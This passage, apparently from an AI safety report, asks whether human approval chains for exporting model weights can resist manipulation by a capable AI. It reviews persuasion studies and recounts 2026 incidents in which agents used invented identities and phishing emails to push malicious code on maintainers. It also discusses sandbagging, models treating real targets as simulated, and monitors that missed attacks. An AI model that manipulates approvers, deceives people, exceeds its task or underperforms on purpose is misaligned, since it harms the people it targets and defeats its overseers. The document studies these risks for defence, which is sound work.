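Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the principle to the people offering the bribe. Two bribers had to agree before they could pay a bribe, and according to Horten they could not communicate. The rule made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's design is closer to a weight export, where the model would bribe the two people who must agree.

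Engineers could be harder or easier to corrupt than these participants. They know that exporting weights without a good reason is wrong, whereas Schikora's instructions avoided any mention of corruption. They would also be risking their careers, and their names would be on the approval. But a model might offer them far more than the €14 that Schikora's participants earned on average, and two engineers who are friends may trust each other with a secret more easily than two anonymous students would. Because of these differences, the 47% figure shouldn't be used in a safety case. The effect of conversation is more likely to carry over, because two people who would both profit from an approval have the same reason to talk each other into it in either setting.

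Discussion seems to affect approvers differently depending on whether they want to spot a mistake or stand to gain from one. In Rank and Jacobson's experiment, nurses who could consult colleagues mostly refused a dangerous drug order, but they had nothing to gain from giving the drug. A company can't tell in advance which situation its approvers are in. If it lets them talk after they record their decisions, they should be able to reverse a refusal only if a third person who wasn't in the discussion agrees.

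## Are human red-teamers a fair stand-in for a capable AI system?

People have played the attacker in every exercise described so far, apart from some phishing emails written by AI. A developer who relies on such exercises needs a reason to believe that human red-teamers manipulate staff at least as well as its AI system would. Recent experiments suggest that AI can manipulate people better than humans can in text conversations, although none involved approvals.

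### The case for human testers

A human tester can do things that a model in a chat window can't, such as visit the office, sit beside an approver at lunch, drop an excuse as soon as somebody looks doubtful, or make a phone call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of phone scams with synthetic voices, cites earlier research which found that people comply more readily in live conversation because they have less time to reflect, and that a caller's accent affects who is deceived. Most of that research assumed human callers. Synthetic voices are now cheap and can convey emotion, so the telephone gives a human less of an advantage than it used to.

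Human testers may also know the organisation well, and the developer can tell them more, such as each approver's past decisions or the rules that trigger a security alert. In these respects, the test can be harder for the approvers to resist than a real attack.

Criminals, who have money at stake, also seem to trust people with the most delicate work. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending a victim online, then steers them into a fake investment. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used AI daily, for example to translate messages and draft replies. But the gangs still handed each victim to a senior human specialist to get the money. This is only weak evidence that people do it better, because the gangs may never have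 compared the two, and insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than AI models.

### When people and AI models compete

In the phishing test at TU Braunschweig, emails written by a security researcher got more clicks than those personalised by AI. An earlier, smaller experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found no difference. It recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who were expecting marketing emails. Ordinary spam got clicks from 12% of its recipients and an email by human experts from 54%. Emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself also got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%.

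Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between the experts and the AI could be 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also sent the same email to their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a different one for each person. The experts might have done better if they had tailored every email, but the researchers found that this took them about 34 minutes per target, while the AI did it for about four cents.

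Conversation gives a persuader more scope than a single email, and the evidence on conversation is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

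The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI models shifted them:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
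| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the topics; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said instead. It improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The last row of the table compares the debaters only with the AI models in their own experiment. Against those models, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so it narrowed slightly more than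 the table suggests.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims shifted opinions further, and false claims were about as effective as true ones. Volunteers were very bad at telling when a persuader had made things up.

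A developer could use this finding by limiting the length of export requests and requiring a source for every claim. But the limited AI still did as well as some of the world's best debaters, so such limits might only bring a model down to the level of a very persuasive person.

In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers came from a company that had collected for the charity for seven years.

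Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading would matter little to someone who wants an export approved, because the approver has to stay persuaded only until the file is sent.

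Gressel and colleagues tested a longer relationship by asking volunteers to chat with two people on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day, for a week. One was in fact an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI but 18% for the human. Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was not human, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it.

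The compliance figures are fragile. Only 22 people finished the study, of whom ten said yes to the AI and four to the human. If those four were all among the ten, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. With less overlap, that figure rises to as much as 18%. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle for the human, and the human partners had only six hours of training.

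Even so, the study suggests that an AI system has advantages besides speed and volume. The researchers told the AI to write 10 to 30 words at a time and made it wait minutes before replying, and it still did better than its human counterparts. Volunteers described it as a good listener who was always pleasant, and such patience and attention may matter more over a week than in a 14-minute argument.

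### Would the lead carry over to approvals?

None of these volunteers was doing a job that required them to say no. Someone with an opinion on housing policy has no procedure to follow and faces no consequences for changing their mind. Installing a puzzle app for a new friend is a small favor. An approver, by contrast, has been trained, can look things up and will have to answer for the decision. A shift of 12.9 points on an opinion scale does not measure how likely such a person is to sign.

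Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over people was 7.0 points among volunteers who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This hints that expertise might give only partial protection. Approvers' training might protect them better, though, because knowing how to check a request is different from knowing about a policy.

The persuaders in that study were also strangers to the volunteers, and the researchers warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. In an approval chain, the captured engineer, whom colleagues trust, can present arguments supplied by the model. None of the experiments tested that combination.

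We don't know whether a model would be better than a skilled tester at getting a bad export approved, or by how much. A developer therefore needs evidence that its testers are at least as capable as the model, rather than assuming the two are equal. That evidence would be hard to provide from the comparisons published so far.

### What a model inside the company can do

In these experiments, each AI system talked to a stranger about one subject. A model that works inside a company has further advantages over a visiting tester, and a few disadvantages.

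A capable AI system can talk to everyone at once, while five testers can keep up only a handful of convincing conversations. A model might discuss ordinary work with all 20 possible approvers, learn which of them dislike paperwork, and advise the engineer to wait until two of those are on duty. Choosing approvers at random makes this harder unless the engineer can choose when to file the request.

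How much an AI system remembers depends on what the company allows. With access to months of conversations, it could have more information about an approver than any tester's notes contain, but it might have less if it starts afresh each morning. The AI in the WhatsApp study sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but the volunteers accepted its apologies for being forgetful. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest removing personal details from what a model remembers. A developer that does this can reasonably give its testers less information about the approvers.

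Human testers have to brief each other and may contradict each other's stories. Copies of a model might coordinate through shared files. They might even follow the same plan without communicating, because each copy would reason in much the same way. If both people approving an export asked an AI assistant whether it looked legitimate, two copies of the same model could give the same false reassurance, and each approver would believe they had checked independently.

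Staff also go to the model for help. A tester has to start a conversation and explain an unusual request, whereas an approver may ask the model to summarise the request or check the reasoning behind it. By then the approver is already relying on the model. This is probably the model's hardest advantage for a human tester to imitate, because it comes from months of being useful.

However, the company can record everything the model writes and have another system search it for signs of manipulation, whereas nobody records what a human tester says over lunch. A tester may therefore get past monitoring that would catch a model, yet fail to persuade approvers whom a model could have persuaded, so a developer should compare the two on each route to the dummy file rather than overall.

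### How a gap grows along the chain

A modest difference between attackers becomes larger when several people must agree. The compliance rates in the WhatsApp study show the arithmetic, though they come from a request to install an app and can't serve as estimates for approvals. If each approver gives way independently, the chance that all of them do is:

| Approvers who must agree | Human attacker (18% each) | AI attacker (46% each) |
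|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 3% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 10% |

The AI succeeds about two and a half times as often as the human with one approver, more than six times as often with two, and about seventeen times as often with three. A developer who wanted to keep attackers' success rate below 1% would conclude from tests with human attackers that three approvers were enough, but would need six against the AI.

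Approvers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. If the same requests fooled everyone, the rates would stay at 18% and 46% for any number of approvers. The gap would stop growing, but both attackers would succeed far more often than the table shows for two or three approvers. Either way, a developer can't assume extra approvers will make up for underestimating the attacker in the test.

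### Success proves more than failure

If a human tester gets both approvals and the dummy file leaves the company, the chain has failed against an attacker of human ability, and the developer can't argue that it would stop a model at least as able. The developer might object that the tester used something the model lacks, such as the chance to read an approver's screen over their shoulder. That objection is fair only if the model couldn't get the same information another way, for instance by asking the engineer to look.

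A tester may fail because the approvers were careful, or because the tester lacked skill or time or chose a poor story. At the rates in the table for two approvers, ten independent attempts by the human attacker would all fail 72% of the time, while ten by the AI would succeed at least once 91% of the time. A developer could therefore easily see every human attempt fail against an approval chain that the model would soon defeat.

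People were already standing in for AI systems in 2002, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ran the first "AI-box" role-plays. He wanted to answer people who said that an AI could safely be kept in a sealed computer because they would simply refuse to release it. In each game, he played the AI and one of these people played the gatekeeper in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. He offered the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 for keeping the AI in, but both gatekeepers let it out. By his own account, he later played three more games for higher stakes and won only one.

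Other players have had mixed results too. Tuxedage reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but lost two games on another occasion.

Yudkowsky's wins in the AI-box games cast doubt on anyone's certainty that no argument could persuade them, since the first gatekeepers were also certain. His losses are weak evidence about what a more capable AI could do. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can study what worked. The games are also a poor guide to approval chains, because his rules gave one gatekeeper sole power and barred that person from consulting real friends during the game. He mentioned a committee of gatekeepers only as an idea for the future.

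### Can a developer repair the test?

The easiest improvement is to give testers more information, which can make up for some of what a model learns about staff from working with them. But there is no good evidence on how much would be enough. The elite debaters had weeks of notice, about 16 hours of paid research over the two experiments and a tool that showed them the AI's own answers, and they still lost. Their extra information was mostly about the topics and the AI, though, and facts about the particular approver might help more.

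A developer can also let the testers use AI. The model could draft the request and answer the approvers' questions at full length, while a person makes the telephone calls and decides when to give up. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, people revised about half of the AI's emails, mostly by changing a few words, and the click rate barely changed. This suggests that human testers add little by polishing a model's writing and would do better to spend their time on what the model can't do.

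The team also needs to get the model's full effort, which developers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to help, or may write weak messages. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a version without that training, or training one specifically to manipulate. Even then, a model with aims of its own might recognise the test and deliberately do badly so that the company relaxes its controls. An older model may be easier to trust but less persuasive. A mixed team's failure is better evidence than a human team's, but it doesn't show what the newest model could achieve.

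Testers could imitate the model's standing as a trusted tool by secretly editing the answers that approvers get when they ask their AI assistant about the dummy request. The approvers would then get false information from a source they already use. Testers would have to limit the edits to that one request so that nobody made a real decision based on false advice.

Finally, a developer can measure the gap between its testers and its model on a shared task and adjust for it. Measuring it on the real approval chain would take far too many bogus requests, but volunteers could judge mock export requests, some argued by testers and some by the model. If the model succeeded twice as often as the testers, the developer would double the success rate per approver that its testers had achieved with real staff. For a chain of two approvers who err independently, this would quadruple the estimated success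 rate.

The difficulty is that the size of the gap depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Human result | AI result | AI relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing clicks, Czybik and colleagues | 24% | 10% | 0.4 times |
| Phishing clicks, Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 54% | the same |
| Shift in policy opinions, elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues | 8.3 points | 12.9 points | 1.6 times |
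| Installing an app, Gressel and colleagues | 18% | 46% | 2.5 times |
| Increase in donations, canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues | 6.6 pence | 21.3 pence | 3.2 times |

The studies in the table used different models and people as well as different tasks, so the table doesn't show which kinds of task favour AI. It does show that a developer can't take a correction factor from one of these studies and apply it to approvals. The shared task has to closely resemble a real export request, and the volunteers need training similar to the approvers' and time to check what they are told. The developer also has to repeat the comparison for each new model.

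A correction factor doesn't help if the testers never succeeded with real staff, because any multiple of zero is zero. The developer would first have to work out how high the true success rate could be given that result, then apply the factor to that upper bound.

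## What happens when an AI system itself seeks approval?

In at least two cases in 2026, AI agents pressed maintainers of open-source software to accept their code. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step.) One maintainer refused and another gave in. Nobody had planned either case as a test of the maintainers, but in both, an AI system sought approval from people who did not know what they were dealing with.

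### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to see the limit of what the models could do.

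According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real open-source project would lead it to its target, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

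Two weeks later, Reuters (2026) reported that someone else had raised the alarm. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the code was harmless and repeated this from a second account, which it ran in the name of an engineer in Germany. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer eventually agreed with him.

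AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code. It also mentions a member of the public who opened the code safely, but does not say that this person had warned the maintainer. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so we don't know what the maintainer would have decided without Demir's warning. Part of the protection came from Demir, who was outside the approval chain and had no duty to look at the code.

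Few people besides the engineer and the approvers would see a request to export model weights, so there would be no bystanders to object. A developer could show pending requests to a wider group of staff who can object but not approve. In an exercise, testers should record who objected first. If a bystander stopped the request, the result is evidence about bystanders and doesn't show whether the approvers would have refused.

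Besides arguing its case to the maintainer, the agent sent deceptive emails to try to get login details, according to SC Media. It could have used those details to accept the code itself. An exercise that covered only the conversation with the maintainer would have missed this attempt.

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

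In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. That review does not seem to have appeared by late October. METR has separately agreed to investigate four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic (2026) does not count the AISI incident among them. AISI and Anthropic each published its own investigation on 23 October.

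### The Fedora patch

In May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux-based operating system Fedora, noticed that an unsupervised AI agent seemed to be operating through a long-standing contributor's account. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, describes a patch that the agent submitted to Fedora's installer, Anaconda. The agent said the patch fixed a bug that made installation fail, but the code dealt with a setting that seemed unrelated to that bug. When the maintainer objected, the agent answered with more and more justifications, which Williamson said "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

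The Anaconda team later reversed the change. By then, two related changes had been released, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

This may not have been an attack. In emails, the account's owner said that someone had stolen his login details. Williamson doubted that the owner had written the emails, but had found nothing that looked outright malicious. The motive is still unknown, and a badly supervised agent trying to fix bugs could have done the same things.

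Whatever the motive, the maintainer seems to have given way because the replies kept coming. Each new argument takes an agent seconds to write, while the reviewer has to read it and work out what is wrong with it. Suppose an approver has a 5% chance of giving way in each round of argument, independently of the other rounds. After 20 rounds, the chance that the approver has given way is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

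A human tester who gives up after the second refusal would never discover this weakness. Testers should therefore agree beforehand on a large number of rounds and record the round in which each approval came. A developer can also limit the rounds, for example by letting a rejected request return only with new evidence that someone other than the requester has checked.

### Why two incidents give no rate

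One refusal and one acceptance do not imply a 50% success rate, because the two agents sought different things from different people by different means.

AISI found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) for Mythos 5. But these figures measure how often agents went beyond their task, and many of the actions, such as setting up accounts, did not involve asking anyone for approval. The only evidence on the attack success rate is one maintainer's refusal of one malicious change. This is weak evidence that the rate is low, because a maintainer who accepted 90% of such changes would still refuse 10% of them.

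The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's bad idea could therefore spread to other runs, so the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent trials would.

In the Fedora case, we don't even know how many attempts the agent made. It sent changes to several projects, and some accepted them, but its account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, no longer exists, and much of the record was lost with it. We know about the case only because Williamson looked through the account's history. Refusals and undetected successes seldom become public, as with fraud.

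The outcome in both accounts also depended on one maintainer's decision, so they don't show how much a second approver would have helped. The code came from people the maintainers barely knew, whereas an engineer who asks for a weight export is a colleague.

### Planned tests on volunteers

In a planned experiment, researchers know how many people the model tried to influence. In an early experiment of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2024, participants made a fictional business decision with the help of an AI assistant. In some groups, the researchers had secretly told the assistant to steer participants to the wrong choice. The more aggressive version of the assistant misled more people but also aroused more suspicion. Those models are long out of date, but an exercise on approvers should still measure both deception and suspicion, because an approver who signs and then calls security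 may leave time to stop the transfer.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in 2025. In March 2026 it published a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested a model on 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India who interacted with it on public policy, finance or health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the concern as AI that changes how people think and behave in negative and deceptive ways. This is narrower than what the persuasion contests between AI models and expert debaters test, because a model could also win those with true and relevant arguments.

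Akbulut and colleagues propose context-specific studies. The mock export requests suggested earlier for comparing testers with a model would provide such a context for approvals.

Such a study needs a comparison group. Suppose volunteers approve 35% of bad requests when a manipulative model argues for them, and 15% when the same requests come with only a plain, accurate description. Manipulation then accounts for 20 percentage points, and carelessness or a confusing form for the other 15. A developer needs this breakdown to choose a remedy, but needs the full 35% to calculate the risk of a bad export.

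Researchers also test whether a model would try to manipulate anyone. Anthropic has run simulations on models from six developers to look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including steering a human co-worker against the instructions of the model's user. These tests can support a trustworthiness argument, but they add little to the harm-limiting claim, which already assumes that the model has tried to manipulate the engineer and succeeded.

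### Getting the model to try

In an AI-run staff exercise, the model itself would write a request to export a dummy file and answer the approvers' questions as the request moved through the company's real approval chain. No developer appears to have published such an exercise.

The first obstacle is the model's refusals, which testers have to count separately. If the model refuses in 60 of 100 attempts and gets both approvals in 8 of the other 40, its success rate is 8% overall but 20% when it tries. The 20% is the relevant figure for the harm-limiting claim, which is about a model that is trying to make the export happen. Testers can reduce refusals by using a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse, or by explaining to the model that the company has authorised the exercise. They should also read a sample of the model's messages to catch feeble requests.

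The July incident shows that recognising a test, or claiming to, can make a model more willing to attack, though it may also make a model hold back. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model into simulated copies of the original test. It often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

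Evaluators have been advised to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said it thought the situation was simulated. The same applies to an approval exercise, because a real approver who wrongly signs at the model's request has made a real mistake, whatever the model believed about the test.

Restraint is harder to interpret. For the harm-limiting claim, testers do not have to catch the model off guard, because they are measuring its skill and can ask for its best effort. The model could still deliberately do badly. Three checks, all on volunteers, would help.

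The testers can vary what they tell the model about the purpose of the study. If it persuades 40% of volunteers when told the results are for a writing course, but 10% when told the company will use them to decide how closely to watch it, it is probably holding back in the second case. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so a model's beliefs about its audience can evidently affect its answers.

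They can also compare the model with its predecessors. If a new model is better at nearly everything but worse at persuading approvers, that drop needs an explanation. Finally, they can train a copy of the model on the task, rewarding it for each volunteer who approves. If its success rate jumps after very little training, that would suggest the model already had the skill.

None of these checks can rule out that a model is consistently underperforming and resisting the training, so here too a successful attempt is stronger evidence than a failed one.

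### A closed and watched channel

Getting the model's full effort means removing some of its safeguards, so the company has to put others around it. AISI had good reason to switch off the filters, but it also left the agents with internet access, and its security team discovered their behaviour afterwards through general monitoring. AISI has since said that it will justify internet access case by case and watch evaluations as they run. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

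For a staff exercise, the model should be able to reach only the approvers taking part, and only through the approval tool and one chat window. It should have no internet access, no email and no way to create accounts. Each attempt should start with a fresh copy of the model that cannot read what earlier copies left behind. This keeps the attempts separate for statistical analysis and prevents the kind of cooperation that AISI saw between its agents.

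A person should read each message before it goes out and hold back any that breaks the rules set for the planted engineer, such as a threat or a bribe. The approvers will usually not notice a delay of a few minutes. An automatic filter can help, but it should judge what the model is about to do and send, not the model's explanation for it. Anthropic tested some of its monitors on another Mythos 5 incident. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards treated the environment as simulated because of it, and would have missed the attack. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

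Testers need a switch that cuts the model off immediately, and someone watching the exercise with the authority to use it, because telling the model to stop is not enough. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from a point before the attack on the project, Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes at that stage to say that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers.

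The goal has to be harmless even if everything else goes wrong. As in the exercise with a planted engineer, the export tool should be able to release only the dummy file, whatever the approvers decide. The overseers, at least one of them independent, should know which version of the model is running, which safeguards are off and what the model may say. When the company tells staff that it runs exercises, it should mention that an AI model may try to mislead them. Afterwards, the testers should correct any false information the model gave the approvers.

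These limits make the model less dangerous than the one AISI tested, because it cannot invent colleagues or seek passwords. The exercise therefore measures only how well it persuades approvers through permitted channels. A developer can test the other routes in a replica of its systems with invented staff. The replica would show whether the model finds a way around the approvers, but not whether a real helpdesk employee would believe its story.

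### From one model to the next

If today's model gets the dummy file out, later models that are at least as persuasive should be able to do the same until the developer changes the approval chain. A failure is evidence only about that version of the model, with the instructions, tools and memory it had and the approvers it faced.

A newer model could behave better and still be more dangerous to the approval chain. In Anthropic's simulated copy of another Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. If they recognised the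 test, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary work. Even if training was the cause, being less willing to do harm does not make a model less able to persuade, and the harm-limiting claim depends on its ability to persuade.

The developer can test each new model on volunteers first, then repeat the exercise on the real approval chain if the model persuades the volunteers more often than the old one did. The developer should test the model before staff start using it, but much of its influence may come from months of working with them. The developer could therefore keep a new model away from the approval tool and the approvers at first, and run the exercise again once the rest of the staff rely on it.

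## How much can a run of failed attacks prove?

Suppose a developer runs 20 exercises on its weight-export rule, each with a planted engineer, and the dummy file never leaves the company. The observed success rate is zero, but the true rate may well be higher. A chain that lets through one attack in ten would still stop all 20 attacks about 12% of the time. The developer can, however, calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

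### The bound after a clean run

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers pick a small probability α, usually 5%, and find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only that often. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for p gives the upper bound

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If 20 attacks all fail, the upper bound on their true success rate at 95% confidence (α = 5%) is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, all 20 would fail less than 5% of the time.

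| Clean attempts | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 4,603 | 0.07% | 0.10% |

For more than about 20 attempts, the 95% bound is close to 3 divided by n, so halving it takes twice as many exercises.

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that a model's attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time as an example of an acceptable threshold. Meeting it takes 4,603 independent attempts with no successes, which would take more than 88 years at one exercise a week. They want this for every task in a set of tests, so ten tasks would take 46,030 attempts. They propose the threshold for inability arguments, where the model itself fails at manipulation. An approval chain might reasonably have a different one, but these figures give an idea of the scale.

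### From one attempt to many

The bound applies to a single attempt, and a model may make many. An attack that works 0.1% of the time would succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A thousand bogus export requests would presumably alert somebody, but a model that works with the whole staff could make many smaller attempts without anyone connecting them.

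Dassanayake and colleagues also give an example of an overall target, which is at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model gets its own weights out. The target covers hacking as well as manipulation. If the model made one attempt a year, the developer would need about three million test attempts, all of them failures, to show at 95% confidence that the chain meets the target, or about three billion if the model made 1,000 attempts a year.

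The target allows for the chance that the model never tries. If the yearly chance that the model captures an engineer and makes one attempt were only 0.1%, a chain that fails 0.1% of the time would be good enough, since 0.001 × 0.001 is one in a million. Exercises can't measure that yearly chance, because the testers stage the attempt themselves.

### Why real exercises prove less than the formula suggests

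The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real exercises usually break both assumptions.

Testers tend to reuse their stories. Suppose they use four stories five times each, and the approvers' reaction depends almost entirely on the story. The 20 requests are then effectively only four independent attempts, and the bound rises from 13.9% to 53%. Reusing approvers causes a similar problem. Twenty requests to the same two careful people provide little evidence about the other 18 who could have received them.

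Staff also learn from exercises. After the testers explain what happened, approvers will probably check export requests more carefully for a while, which makes the next exercise easier to pass. If their caution has faded by the time of a real attack, the year's results will overstate how well they can resist it. Testers can check for this by comparing results from exercises held soon after a previous one with results from those held months later.

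The bound applies to the average attack like those the testers tried, but a model can learn from excuses that fail and switch to better ones.

The organisation may also change during the exercises. If the developer replaced its approval tool halfway through the 20 exercises, only ten of them tested the present tool, and the bound rises to 26%. The developer should also restart the count after fixing a weakness in its approval chain that an exercise revealed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident in the repair seems to be a long run without failures.

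A record can also look clean because nobody recorded the failures. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had got into real systems, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that turned off the safety filters and the logging for contractors' conversations. For an export exercise, testers should check the outside server themselves to see whether the dummy file arrived. They should also keep a list of every exercise they planned, so that nobody can omit the embarrassing ones unnoticed.

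Finally, the test itself may rest on a false assumption, such as that human testers are as persuasive as the model. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. Suppose the developer has its 4,603 clean attempts but thinks there is a 5% chance that the testers were too weak. The cautious estimate of the success rate is then

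0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

Almost all of that comes from doubt about the testers, and running more exercises with the same testers would not reduce it.

### What software engineers learned about testing

Engineers reached similar conclusions about the software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy long enough to expect a single failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

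They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. An approval chain also receives few requests, but it can't be tested quickly, because each exercise takes an approver's real working time and anyone who got 50 export requests in a day would know something was going on.

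Butler and Finelli also show how testing can miss failures that several programs share. Suppose three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask what someone should believe about the future after seeing a run without failures. If that person starts with no opinion about the system's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. The result for exercises is almost the same. A developer that starts by treating every attack success rate as equally likely, and then sees 20 attacks fail, should put the chance that the next 20 all fail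 at 51%.

Someone who already had good reasons for confidence can be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if the requirement is far beyond what the test can demonstrate, nearly all the confidence must come from those prior reasons.

Finding and fixing weaknesses is still worthwhile, though it brings diminishing returns. In one data set, the testers of a command and control system increased total testing time nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. The most frequent faults were fixed first, which left the rare ones.

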